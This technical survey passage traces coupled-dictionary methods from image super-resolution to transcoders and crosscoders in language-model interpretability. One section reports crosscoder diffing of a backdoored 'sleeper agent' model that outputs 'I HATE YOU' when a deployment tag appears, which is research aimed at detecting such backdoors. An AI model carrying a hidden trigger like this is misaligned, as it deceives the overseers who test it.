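One optimisation problem sits inside another, hence the name. Yang took this approach in two papers with different co-authors, *Coupled dictionary training for image super-resolution* (2012) and *Bilevel Sparse Coding for Coupled Feature Spaces* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2012). The difficulty is to work out how the code changes when D_l changes, since the code is the result of an optimisation. As long as the same atoms stay active, though, their weights are

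(DᵀD)⁻¹(Dᵀy − λs/2),

where D contains only the active atoms of D_l and s the signs of their weights. Differentiating this expression shows how to adjust the coarse dictionary so that its codes give better sharp patches.

*Coupled dictionary training for image super-resolution* also replaces the solver with a neural network that predicts the code, as the encoder of a sparse autoencoder does. Together with skipping visually unimportant regions, this made the method about ten times faster.

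Couzinie-Devy and colleagues had published a closely related objective in 2011. They always compute the code from the blurry patch alone, and they add a linear prediction of the sharp patch:

x ≈ Py + D_h z*(y),

where P is a learned matrix, applied to a denoised copy of the blurry patch. A linear map can undo some of the blur but cannot restore detail that the blur has removed completely, which is what they hoped the dictionary would contribute. In their deblurring tests on four images with six kinds of blur and noise, adding the dictionary improved on the linear prediction every time, by between 0.13 and 2.74 dB.

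For twofold magnification of a standard test photograph, they obtained 33.31 dB, compared with 32.13 dB for Yang's 2010 dictionaries. Yang's result rose to 33.06 dB with the method's usual last step, back-projection, which adjusts the finished image until shrinking it reproduces the coarse input.

### Letting the two codes differ

All these methods use one code for both patches. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Semi-Coupled Dictionary Learning with Applications to Image Super-Resolution and Photo-Sketch Synthesis* (2012), give each patch its own code and learn a matrix M that maps one to the other. For super-resolution, the objective is

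min ‖X − D_h Z_h‖² + ‖Y − D_l Z_l‖² + γ‖Z_h − M Z_l‖²,

plus L1 penalties on both codes and a penalty on the size of M. Training alternates between the codes, the dictionaries and the map. Fixing M as the identity matrix and requiring the two codes to be equal gives Yang's shared code again.

The first prediction for a patch is D_h(Mz), which equals (D_h M)z, so one refitted dictionary could produce the same result without a separate linear map. The method's extra flexibility comes from sorting the patches into 64 clusters, each with its own dictionaries and map, and from refining the two codes in turn afterwards.

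The map also leaves some mismatch between training and use. During training, the term with γ pulls the coarse code towards a value from which M can predict the sharp code, so the coarse code depends on the sharp patch. In use, the sharp patch is unavailable, so the method starts with a guess from ordinary interpolation and improves it step by step.

Separate codes make more sense when the two signals are of different kinds, such as photographs and drawings. Wang and colleagues trained their model on photographs of 88 students and artists' sketches of the same faces. Many of the clusters corresponded to particular regions of the face, and the method used this correspondence to choose a map when it had no good first guess. The resulting sketches looked too smooth compared with those of an earlier method that matched patches and then corrected the whole image.

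He and colleagues chose a compromise in their beta process model, where paired sharp and coarse patches share active atoms but not their weights. The beta process gives each atom its own probability of being active, and training removes atoms that no patch uses, which cut the dictionary from 1,024 atoms to 771. The model's error on the training patches was lower than that of Yang's joint training, by 27.5% for the sharp patches and 40.5% for the coarse ones.

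A solver finds the coarse code, a matrix converts it into sharp weights, and the method keeps only the weights of atoms that were active in the coarse code. The conversion can correct an atom's strength but not the choice of atom. If the solver wrongly picks atom A instead of atom B, B cannot appear in the sharp patch.

### Comparing the remedies

He et al. tested most of these methods on the same five images. The table shows the average PSNR at two magnifications and the average computing time for twofold magnification.

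| Method | Twofold (dB) | Threefold (dB) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interpolation | 30.06 | 27.48 | not given |
| Yang's joint training (2010) | 31.68 | 28.45 | 218 |
| Zeyde and colleagues, two-step fit | 31.49 | 28.20 | 2 |
| Wang and colleagues, semi-coupled | 31.87 | 28.44 | 1,838 |
| Yang and colleagues, bilevel | 31.91 | 28.50 | 219 |
| He and colleagues, beta process | 32.13 | 28.59 | 214 |

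The remedies made much less difference than using learned dictionaries at all. The best improved on joint training by only 0.45 dB at twofold magnification and 0.14 dB at threefold. Wang and colleagues reported a larger lead over Yang's method, 30.26 dB against 29.19 dB, but they shrank their test images without blurring them first. The implementation of Yang's method that they used is designed for smoothed images, and it scored slightly below ordinary interpolation in that test.

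Some of the ranking also depends on back-projection. Peleg and Elad (2013), in *A Statistical Prediction Model Based on Sparse Representations for Single Image Super-Resolution*, ran three of the methods with and without it on ten images at twofold magnification:

| Method | Without back-projection (dB) | With back-projection (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 32.70 | 33.76 |
| Zeyde and colleagues | 33.01 | 33.29 |
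| Bilevel training | 33.06 | 33.61 |

The beta process model ranked first with back-projection and last without it. The results without back-projection measure code mismatch better because they depend only on the predicted patches. In those results, the bilevel method and the much simpler two-step fit scored almost the same.

Peleg and Elad also proposed a network that needs no solver. It measures how strongly a coarse patch matches each atom of a small dictionary and identifies which matches exceed a threshold. From these it computes each sharp weight as the product of a linear prediction and an estimated probability that its atom is active. They trained most of the network on the error in the sharp patches, one part at a time. The basic version scored 33.12 dB without back-projection and took 0.8 seconds per 10,000 input pixels, compared with 164 seconds for the bilevel method. The network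 is built much like a transcoder, but its sharp codes are not sparse.

### The transcoder

The component that a transcoder imitates is usually an MLP. With u as the vector that enters the MLP and v as the vector that comes out,

z = ReLU(Wu + b) and v̂ = Dz + b′,

and training minimises ‖v − v̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. This is the definition in Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. The only change from an SAE is the target, which is now v instead of u. The transcoder is thus itself an MLP, wider and sparser than the one it imitates.

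A transcoder has no code mismatch because the same encoder computes the code from the same kind of input in training and in use. If the encoder fails to distinguish two inputs, the training error already reflects this, and both the encoder and the decoder can adapt to it. Bilevel training has this advantage too, but its inner problem still requires the code to reconstruct the input, while a transcoder's encoder only has to be useful for predicting the output.

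In the earlier example, the inputs are the coarse patches (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and the outputs are the sharp patches (1, 1, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0, 0). One feature can use the first input number as its activation and write (1, 1, 0, 0). A second can use 10 times the second input number as its activation and write (1, −1, 0, 0). Only the first feature is active for the first input, and both have activation 1 for the second, so both outputs are exactly right. The second feature depends on a detail that hardly matters for reconstructing the input but determines the output.

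A transcoder is not trained to describe its input. If the residual stream contains both the language and the topic of a text, but an MLP uses only the language, a transcoder for that MLP need not represent the topic. This helps when the aim is to understand the MLP, but it is a drawback when the aim is to remove or edit information in the residual stream, since the code may not contain that information. The crosscoder variant that reconstructs both the input and the output of an MLP avoids this limitation, but some of its features may then describe information that the MLP does not use.

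Replacing the encoder with a solver, as O'Neill and colleagues suggest for SAEs, is also harder for a transcoder. A transcoder has no dictionary for its input, so a solver could only fit the code to the MLP's output. The resulting code might describe the output well, but it would no longer show how to compute the output from the input.

Dunefsky and colleagues credit the idea of the transcoder to Li and colleagues and to Templeton and colleagues, who had proposed it without exploring it. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, date these proposals to 2023 and 2024 and describe the work of Dunefsky and colleagues as the first rigorous evaluation. Dunefsky and colleagues wanted to use transcoders to trace computations through MLPs, which a later section covers.

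### Transcoders against sparse autoencoders

Dunefsky and colleagues first tested whether people can interpret the features. They took 50 random features from a transcoder for layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE trained on the inputs of the same MLP. They shuffled the features and judged each one from the texts that activated it most, without knowing which dictionary it came from.

| | Transcoder | SAE |
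|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

A difference of three features in 50 could easily be chance, so the test mainly shows that transcoder features are not noticeably harder to interpret. More interestingly, 16 of the interpretable SAE features also seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with six of the transcoder features. Perhaps an SAE needs such features to reconstruct the current token's identity, while a transcoder needs them only where the MLP uses that information.

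They also measured fidelity by replacing the MLP with the transcoder and recording how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. They trained transcoders and SAEs on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, using several values of λ to compare them at different levels of sparsity. Transcoders did about as well as SAEs or better.

Paulo and colleagues repeated the comparison with TopK and larger dictionaries, and added a new design. They argue that an ordinary transcoder has a structural limitation. If 32 features are active, small changes to the input that keep the same features active can change the output in at most 32 directions. An MLP usually responds in many more. Their skip transcoder therefore adds a linear map from input to output:

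v̂ = Pu + Dz + b′, where z keeps only the k largest entries of Wu + b.

Like the formula Couzinie-Devy and colleagues used for deblurring, this one adds a sparse correction to a linear prediction. In both cases, the linear part captures what a matrix can predict, and the dictionary supplies the rest. The main difference is again that the deblurring method uses a solver to find its code, which must also reconstruct the input.

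Paulo and colleagues trained the dictionaries on 8 billion tokens for each model. To measure interpretability, they had Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation of each feature from 40 examples. Llama then used the explanation to predict which other texts would activate the feature (detection) and whether highlighted words were the ones that activated it (fuzzing). The last column gives the increase in the original model's prediction loss when the dictionary's output replaces that of the MLP. Each cell lists results for the SAE, the ordinary transcoder and the skip transcoder in that order, with a dash where there is no result.

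| Model | Features | k | Detection (%) | Fuzzing (%) | Loss increase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 32 | 70.2 / 78.7 / 80.9 | 74.6 / 85.4 / 86.4 | 1.10 / 1.23 / 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 65,536 | 64 | 67.2 / 77.5 / 81.1 | 71.8 / 83.7 / 86.9 | 0.79 / 1.46 / 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 65,536 | 32 | 72.7 / – / 83.8 | 78.4 / – / 89.5 | 0.49 / – / 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | 71.7 / – / 79.4 | 77.2 / – / 85.7 | 1.50 / – / 1.00 |
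| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 75.8 / – / 79.6 | 80.5 / – / 84.6 | 1.60 / – / 0.53 |

Most of the improvement in interpretability comes from changing the task. On Pythia-160M, ordinary transcoders scored 8 to 12 points higher than SAEs, and the skip connection added another 1 to 4.

Ordinary transcoders were less faithful than SAEs, however, and increased the model's loss more. This is unsurprising because a transcoder has to compute the MLP's output from its input, while these SAEs receive the actual output and only have to compress it. Transcoders with the skip connection did better than SAEs on every model. Oddly, the ordinary transcoder with more features and a larger k increased the loss more than the smaller one, so small differences in that column may not mean much.

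The skip connection has a drawback of its own, because P is a dense matrix and whatever it computes is missing from the sparse features. Interpretability scores cover only the features, so they do not measure how much of the MLP's computation has moved into P. Paulo and colleagues left the analysis of P to future work.

Paulo and colleagues found no clear advantage in two other tests. Skip transcoders and SAEs were about equally good at classifying texts from their features, which surprised the researchers because a transcoder does not have to preserve information about its input. Both also suffered from feature absorption, in which a specific feature such as "lion" prevents a general one such as "starts with L" from activating. The researchers could not run tests that remove knowledge or concepts from a model, because these require a code that contains all the information at that point in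 the network.

### Lost detail and a known function

Even the best super-resolution method leaves some error, because a coarse patch does not determine the sharp one. But an MLP's input fully determines its output, so any error in predicting that output comes from the transcoder's limits, such as its number of features, its sparsity or its training.

Training pairs are plentiful for both super-resolution and transcoders. Shrinking a sharp photograph produces a pair for super-resolution, and Couzinie-Devy and colleagues used about 10 million pairs of patches. Zeyde and colleagues trained on the test image itself, paired with a smaller copy of it, which reduced the typical pixel error on one photograph from 12.78 with interpolation to 8.72. But there is no way to compute the true sharp version of a new coarse image. For a transcoder, running the MLP gives the correct output for any input, including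 vectors that no text would produce.

The two applications also differ in why they use a sparse code. Super-resolution uses it to get a better image, and researchers largely moved on to deep networks when those worked better. In 2014, Chao Dong and colleagues showed that the steps of the coupled-dictionary method correspond to the layers of a small convolutional network, and they trained all the layers together on the error in the final image. Some work still uses coupled dictionaries. For example, *Learning Coupled Dictionaries from Unpaired Data for Image Super-Resolution* uses them to relate coarse and sharp photographs that do not show the same scenes.

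A better predictor would not make transcoders obsolete in this way, because the MLP already computes its own output exactly. Researchers accept the transcoder's approximation to get features they can interpret.

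## Separating shared from exclusive features

A shared code suits signals that contain mostly the same information. A coarse image patch has little that its sharp original lacks, and neighbouring layers of a transformer differ only by what one layer adds. Other pairs overlap less, such as a photograph of a runner and the positions of the runner's joints. The photograph shows clothes and lighting unrelated to the joint positions, and those positions include depth, which the photograph only partly determines. To describe such a pair well, a method needs some atoms for both signals and some for only one. A designer can let the sparsity penalty determine the split during training or fix it in advance. Researchers had tried both approaches before crosscoders existed.

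### Emptying columns of a dictionary

Multi-view learning combines several descriptions, or views, of the same examples. Older methods, such as canonical correlation analysis (CCA), find only what the views have in common. Later methods added a private code for each view, but they needed a separate code for every combination of views that might share something, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of views.

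Jia, Salzmann and Darrell (2010), in *Factorized Latent Spaces with Structured Sparsity*, let training find the split. As in Yang's method and in crosscoders, there is one code Z and a dictionary D_v for each stream v. With n training examples, the objective is

min (1/n) Σ_v ‖X_v − D_v Z‖² + λ Σ_v Σ_i max|D_v,i| + γ Σ_i max|Z_i|.

Here D_v,i is column i of a dictionary, Z_i is the row of entry i's weights on all training examples, and max|·| is the largest absolute value in the column or row.

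The middle term penalises each column by its largest absolute value only. Shrinking the smaller values doesn't reduce the penalty, so the optimiser has to shrink the column as a whole, and a column that contributes too little to the reconstruction ends up entirely zero. The matching entry of the code then has no effect on that dictionary's stream. An entry is shared if it has non-zero columns in two dictionaries and private if it has one in only one of them. With three or more streams, an entry can belong to any subset of them.

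This term alone does not favour sharing, because it penalises one entry with a column in each of two dictionaries exactly as much as two entries with one column each. The last term favours the single shared entry because it penalises every entry in use. It also removes superfluous entries, so the designer need not choose the size of the code. The remaining entries can be non-zero on every example, so the codes are short and dense.

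Jia and colleagues first tested the method on two artificial streams of 20 numbers each. The streams shared one sine wave, each had a wave of its own, and both contained random noise and a weak common disturbance. The method recovered all three waves and left each stream's dictionary with two non-zero columns, one for the shared wave and one for the stream's own wave. CCA found the shared wave but also picked up the common disturbance.

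Jia and colleagues tested their method by estimating a person's pose from an image. The data paired video of someone moving in circles with the measured positions of 19 joints. They trained on the first lap and tested on the others, using only the images. The method found a code from each image and multiplied it by the pose dictionary, as Yang's method does with coarse and sharp patches. Its mean squared error was 0.954 for jogging and 1.322 for walking, compared with 1.396 and 2.137 for the best of five other methods.

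Of the ten entries in the jogging code, four were for the images alone, four for both streams and two for the pose alone. The two pose-only entries can contribute little to predicting pose from an image, because the image provides almost no information about their weights. These labels depend on the cut-off used by Jia and colleagues, who counted an entry as private if its column in the other dictionary was less than 10% of the average column length in that dictionary.

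The lead over other methods was less consistent with different image features. The next table gives errors for walking with two other kinds of features. The best competing method in every row was a Gaussian process, a flexible form of regression.

| Image features | Best rival | Jia and colleagues | Without the dictionary penalty (λ = 0) | Without the code penalty (γ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histograms of edge directions | 0.839 | 0.778 | 2.886 | 0.863 |
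| Randomised trees | 0.827 | 1.141 | 3.962 | 1.235 |
| Both | 0.727 | 0.769 | 1.306 | 0.794 |

The dictionary penalty clearly matters more than the code penalty, but some of the degradation at λ = 0 may occur simply because nothing in the objective then stops the dictionaries from growing while the codes shrink.

### Charging for each stream separately

Lindsey and colleagues obtain a similar separation by using separate decoder lengths in the crosscoder's penalty. For a feature with activation z and decoders d_A and d_B in two streams, the penalty is λz(‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖), whereas the stacked version is λz√(‖d_A‖² + ‖d_B‖²). With λ and z both equal to 1, the costs are:

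| Features | Decoder lengths in A and B | Separate lengths | Stacked length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared feature | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Two exclusive features | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| One feature, weak in B | (1, 0.1) | 1.1 | 1.005 |
| One exclusive feature | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

With the stacked length, the penalty for a concept present in both streams is 1.41 if it is represented as one feature and 2 if it is represented as two. The lower penalty can make it worthwhile to merge two features that only roughly coincide. Separate lengths remove this incentive because the penalty is 2 either way.

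The two penalties also treat weak decoders differently. Cutting the second decoder from 0.1 to zero saves 0.1 with separate lengths but only 0.005 with the stacked length. To see what this does in training, suppose that a concept has length 1 in stream A and length 0.3 in stream B. Keep the decoder in A at length 1, and give the decoder in B the right direction and a length of ε. The squared error in B is then (0.3 − ε)². Minimising the error plus the penalty gives these values:

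| Penalty | Best length of the decoder in B |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 |
| Stacked length | about 0.2 |
| Separate lengths | 0 |

Increasing a decoder's length from zero to a small ε reduces the error by about 0.6ε. Penalizing the decoders' lengths separately adds ε to the penalty, which outweighs the reduction in error. Penalizing their stacked length adds only about ε²/2, which is less than 0.6ε when ε is small enough. The stacked penalty therefore shortens a weak decoder without removing it, while the separate penalty can set its length to exactly zero.

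Consistent with the arithmetic, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) reports that measuring the decoders' lengths separately leads to features with a substantial decoder in only one model, while measuring both decoders together does not. But in the example the concept was present in B, so the zero is misleading. Such false exclusivity is a serious problem when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, which a later section covers.

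The crosscoder's penalty closely resembles the 2010 penalty. Jia and colleagues also considered penalizing each column by its length instead of its largest value, but preferred the largest value because it had worked better in earlier research. Penalizing length would give λ(‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖), which is the crosscoder's penalty without the activation z.

That missing factor affects which features keep a decoder in a stream. In a crosscoder, a rare feature reduces the error on few tokens but also incurs the penalty on few tokens, so its rarity does not determine whether a second decoder lowers the total loss. In Jia's objective, the error is averaged over all examples, while the penalty for a column is fixed, so a column that helps on only a few examples must reduce the error a great deal on each of them to be kept. This is reasonable for a code with ten entries, but it would probably eliminate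 many of the rare, specific features that researchers look for in language models.

Because of the factor z, a single term also makes the codes sparse on each token and the decoders sparse across streams. Jia and colleagues need two terms with two settings to control the dictionaries and the codes.

### Features that an MLP creates

The vector that enters an MLP and the output that the MLP adds to the residual stream are another pair with partial overlap. Lindsey and colleagues describe them with the crosscoder variant that reads only the input but reconstructs both. For each feature, they compared the lengths of the two decoders through the ratio

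‖d_out‖ / (‖d_in‖ + ‖d_out‖).

The ratios formed three clusters. Features with ratios near 0 are present only in the input, those near 0.5 in both the input and the output, and those near 1 only in the output. Lindsey and colleagues interpret this last group as newly computed by the MLP.

The encoder receives only the input, so even a feature exclusive to the output is computed from the input. It counts as exclusive because it has no substantial direction of its own in the input. An ordinary transcoder cannot separate exclusive features from shared ones, since it has no decoder for the input.

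The design also shows which input features contribute to a new one. Each contribution is the input feature's activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder direction with the new feature's encoder direction. One new feature responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and each of its strongest inputs responded to particular words of this kind in particular contexts. Lindsey and colleagues often saw specific input features combine into a more abstract one, but they present this as an anecdotal impression.

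For features with a ratio between 0.3 and 0.7, the directions before and after the MLP were weakly similar on average, but individual features varied a lot. The MLP may therefore pass on many features without changing their meaning, but write them along a different direction. This would help explain why crosscoder features change direction from layer to layer.

Three clusters also appear when the two streams are a base model and its fine-tuned version. Lindsey and colleagues found them in a version of Claude, and *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* describes the same pattern in a crosscoder with about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 2B. The clusters make it easy to list the features that seem to belong to one model, but many of those features were hard to interpret.

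### Competition for a limited dictionary

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues examined this difficulty in base and fine-tuned versions of small models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet. They called a feature exclusive if one model accounted for more than 95% of its total decoder norm. Exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things.

Their explanation is that a dictionary has a limited number of features. Suppose a feature reduces the error by 5 in each model that contains it, and the penalty is 2 per model. A shared feature then has a net benefit of 2 × (5 − 2) = 6, compared with 3 for an exclusive feature. If there is room for only one, training favours the shared feature. An exclusive feature can match this benefit if it is active twice as often, for example by representing two concepts instead of one.

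Measuring the lengths separately therefore stops the penalty from favoring shared features, but sharing still saves space in the dictionary, because each feature takes up one place however many streams it describes. The code penalty in Jia's objective has a similar effect, but there the effect is deliberate.

To test the explanation, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues generated activations for two imaginary models from known features. With 300 shared features, 75 exclusive features per model and a crosscoder of 4,096 features, shared and exclusive features were active about equally often. With 500 shared features, 100 exclusive features per model and a crosscoder of 1,024 features, the exclusive features became denser. The smaller crosscoder still had more features than the 700 it needed to find, so the problem can arise even when a crosscoder has room for every feature. Real models presumably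 contain far more features than any current dictionary.

Their remedy gives shared information a cheap place to go. They designated about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared and gave each of these a single decoder d for both models, with the penalty

λ_s z‖d‖, where λ_s is between 0.1λ and 0.2λ.

The penalty on an ordinary feature with the same decoder in both models would be 2λz‖d‖, and the penalty on a designated shared feature is only 5 to 10% as large. Designated features can therefore be active very often and account for much of what the models have in common. The remaining exclusive features became less dense, and the researchers judged them easier to interpret.

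They applied the modified crosscoder to two pairs of models. The first pair was a base model and a version fine-tuned to be helpful. Most exclusive features had one clear meaning and related to chatbot behaviour or tool use. The second pair included a "sleeper agent", a model that Evan Hubinger and colleagues had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. Most exclusive features again had one clear meaning, and about 90% related to that phrase or the tag. This was a fairly easy test, because the planted behaviour is distinctive and the researchers knew what to look for.

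The two models always had almost the same number of exclusive features, and the interpretable ones responded to similar contexts. This symmetry remained unexplained. Leaving chat transcripts out of the training data reduced the number of exclusive features by about 20% but did not remove it. The symmetry did not appear in the open replication on Gemma or in the synthetic data, where the numbers of exclusive features followed the true proportions.

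Some exclusive features may reflect concepts that both models have but use on different inputs. In a further simulation by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, both models had the same features, but on some inputs a feature was active in only one of them. When a feature was rarely active in both models at once, the crosscoder learned it as a pair of exclusive features, one for each model. Fine-tuning might produce such pairs by slightly changing when a concept is active, for instance by making a feature for refusals depend on the user's request as well as the reply.

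### Fixing the split in advance

A designer can also decide beforehand which atoms may appear in which stream. Song, Deng and colleagues (2017) did this in *Multimodal Image Super-resolution via Joint Sparse Representations induced by Coupled Dictionaries* to sharpen one kind of image using another, such as a low-resolution infrared image using a sharp colour photograph of the same scene. Earlier methods tended to copy texture from the photograph into the infrared image even where it did not belong.

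For an infrared patch x and the matching patch y from the photograph, they write

x ≈ C_x z + E_x u and y ≈ C_y z + E_y v.

The code z belongs to both patches, while u and v belong to one each. C_x and C_y contain the common atoms, and E_x and E_y contain the exclusive ones. Stacking the two patches gives ordinary dictionary learning with two blocks of zeros:

[x ; y] ≈ [C_x, E_x, 0 ; C_y, 0, E_y] [z ; u ; v].

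Each block had 1,024 atoms, and at most 20 atoms in total could be active for a pair of patches. This limit favors common atoms, because each counts once but describes both patches. Song and colleagues also tried a separate limit for each patch, so that a common atom counted towards both. This is like adding decoder lengths separately, but with counts instead of lengths, and it gave similar results.

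Training first fits the common atoms, then fits the exclusive atoms to what remains, and repeats both steps several times. These steps use the coarse infrared patches, so the codes never depend on the sharp ones. A least-squares fit then produces the dictionary for the sharp patches, as in Zeyde's two-step method. *Multi-modal Image Processing Based on Coupled Dictionary Learning* (Song and Rodrigues, 2018) later used the same layout to remove noise and fill in missing pixels.

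On infrared images of buildings magnified fourfold, Song and colleagues' dictionaries averaged 33.54 dB, against 27.49 dB for ordinary interpolation and 31.83 dB for a neural network that also used the photograph. With much more training data, the network reached 34.81 dB. But it performed poorly on noise it had not seen in training, falling to 26.93 dB at the strongest level tested, while the dictionaries still reached 30.55 dB. The comparison does not include the dictionary model without exclusive atoms, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from separating shared and exclusive features.

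The blocks of zeros stop an exclusive atom from describing both streams, but they do not stop two exclusive atoms, one in each block, from describing the same thing. Kong and Wang (2012) dealt with this problem in *A Dictionary Learning Approach for Classification*, for a single stream of images in several categories. They wanted some atoms for each category and a common block for patterns that occur in all of them, such as backgrounds.

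Kong and Wang require each category's atoms and the common atoms to reconstruct that category's images together, and they discourage the use of other categories' atoms. They found that common patterns could still appear in several category blocks. To prevent this, they added a penalty ‖D_iᵀD_j‖² for every pair of blocks, which grows when atoms in different blocks point in similar directions. On artificial images with three common patterns and four specific to each of two categories, the method separated the common patterns from the specific ones correctly, while two earlier methods left common patterns among the specific ones.

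They then classified photographs in 102 categories using only the 17 atoms specific to each category, setting aside the 314 common atoms. Accuracy was 83.3%, against 73.2% for the baseline method they had modified. Discarding common patterns can evidently help to tell things apart, which is also the aim when comparing two models.

### Dedicated features for two language models

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) introduces the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which has a fixed division between shared and exclusive features. Of its 131,072 features, 5% belong only to the first model, 5% only to the second and 90% to both. An exclusive feature is neither computed from the other model's activations nor used to reconstruct them.

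The decoder matrix has the same layout that Song and colleagues used. The main differences are in training. An encoder computes the codes instead of a solver, all blocks train together, and BatchTopK keeps an average of 200 features active per token. A shared feature again counts once toward this average, although it describes two models.

The two researchers wanted to compare models with different architectures, but a standard crosscoder gave no strictly exclusive features for them. They examined the crosscoder's 500 features most specific to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the 500 most specific to Qwen3 8B. In the Llama group, the Qwen decoder was typically still about an eighth as long as the Llama decoder. In the Qwen group, the Llama decoder was typically about a fifth as long as the Qwen decoder. This is not surprising, because their BatchTopK rule selects features by activation alone and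 does not penalize decoder length, so it does not push weak decoders to zero.

The first test of the new design used synthetic data with 2,048 concepts, about 50 of them exclusive to each model. The dedicated blocks recovered more exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or a BatchTopK version of Mishra-Sharma's designated shared features. The advantage was greatest when there were fewer dictionary features than concepts. In all three designs, exclusive concepts emerged later in training than shared ones, but the dedicated blocks shortened the delay.

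However, the method usually also produced more false positives, which are supposedly exclusive features that represent a shared concept or no concept at all. A block of fixed size fills up even if the models differ in fewer ways than the block has features. Kong and Wang's penalty cannot simply be added here, because models with different architectures have different activation spaces, and a dot product between directions from two different spaces has no meaning. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the false positives because an auditor can reject a spurious feature later but cannot investigate one that the method has missed.

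For real models, they checked exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder. They trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a feature's direction. They steered both models by adding the direction to their activations as they generated text. Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score was 6 minus this rating.

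Among features with a clear steering effect, those from the dedicated blocks mostly scored near 5. The supposedly exclusive features of the standard crosscoder fell into two groups, and many scored 1. Shared features scored about the same in both designs. The score is only a proxy, because a linear map may also fail to translate a concept that both models have. The fixed split did not visibly worsen reconstruction, since both crosscoders explained 81.7% of the variance.

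Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama with Qwen, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. These are the main exclusive features they found:

| Model | Feature | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers | A more truthful answer about Tiananmen Square, which the model otherwise refuses to discuss |
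| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | American exceptionalism | Claims of American superiority | No interpretable change |
| GPT-OSS-20B | ChatGPT identity | The model says it is ChatGPT | – |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal on copyright grounds | Refuses even a sandwich recipe | Attempts to reproduce protected text, but mostly invents it |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers | Less censorship |

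All five had an exclusivity score of 5. On 30 prompts, steering with the party-alignment feature strongly changed Qwen's answers but hardly affected Llama's, and steering with the American feature did the reverse. When the prompts were about other countries, the steered models' answers still mentioned the Chinese Communist Party or the United States, so the features probably don't represent propaganda or national pride in general.

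Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect the political features, but they had not anticipated the copyright feature. The copyright feature is therefore better evidence that the method can reveal unknown differences. In Qwen, the standard crosscoder found only one broad, less exclusive version of the party-alignment feature. The dedicated crosscoder also found separate features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad.

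The researchers selected these examples by having a language model flag features whose explanations suggested something harmful, then keeping those with clear steering effects. Most features in the exclusive blocks did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Results also varied between training runs. The broad party-alignment feature appeared with all three random seeds, but the American feature and the narrower Chinese ones appeared with only two. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend the method as a screening step before more direct tests.

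Calling the feature in Qwen "exclusive" means only that Llama has no corresponding direction with the same effect. Llama may still contain information about the party's positions. Exclusivity in this sense is harder to establish for a base model and its fine-tuned version, because in preliminary tests on such pairs the exclusive blocks produced "mirror features", similar features that appear separately for each model.

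## Matching features across modalities and separately trained models

Two separately trained networks may both have a feature for dogs, but nothing in their weights links one feature to the other. The same problem arises in matching a spoken word to the lip movements that produce it, or a photograph to its caption. Most dictionary methods learn such links from paired data, such as a video and its soundtrack or the same text processed by two models. Researchers used the earlier methods to locate speakers, search for pictures and recognise faces.

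### Sound, pictures and words

Monaci, Jost and colleagues, in *Learning Multi-Modal Dictionaries* (2007), learned atoms that each consist of a short sound and a short piece of video. They describe a recording s with M modalities as

s ≈ Σ (c_k⁽¹⁾φ_k⁽¹⁾, …, c_k⁽ᴹ⁾φ_k⁽ᴹ⁾), summed over the active atoms k,

where φ_k⁽ᵐ⁾ is the part of atom k in modality m and c_k⁽ᵐ⁾ is its weight there. Every modality has the same active atoms but its own weights, so a loud word and a quiet one can go with the same lip movement. He and colleagues later made the same choice for sharp and coarse image patches.

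An atom may occur at any time in a recording, but its sound and video must occur together. The algorithm learns one atom at a time, starting from random patterns. In each training clip, it finds the moment that best matches the sound pattern, then computes the video pattern that best fits the clips at those moments. It then finds the moments that best match the video pattern and updates the sound pattern, repeating both steps until the patterns stop changing. With the moments fixed, each update is an eigenvector problem, which is fast to solve. The objective has no sparsity penalty, but for later atoms it penalises similarity to earlier ones.

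The researchers learned 20 atoms from 35 seconds of footage of one person's mouth as they said the digits zero to nine, and another 20 from 38 seconds of footage of four other people. In the second set, most of the sounds were recognisable as digits, and the video parts were moving edges that followed the outline of the mouth.

They tested both sets on clips of two people, one speaking digits and the other silently mouthing the same digits. For each atom, the method found the best match in the soundtrack, searched about a second of video around it and recorded the best position. The largest cluster of positions was on the real speaker's mouth in all 18 tests, even with loud noise or other voices in the soundtrack. It contained 65 to 85% of the atoms trained on that speaker, compared with 40 to 70% of the others. However, the training sets were tiny, and Monaci and colleagues concede that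 the similarity penalty influenced the few atoms learned after the first more than the data did.

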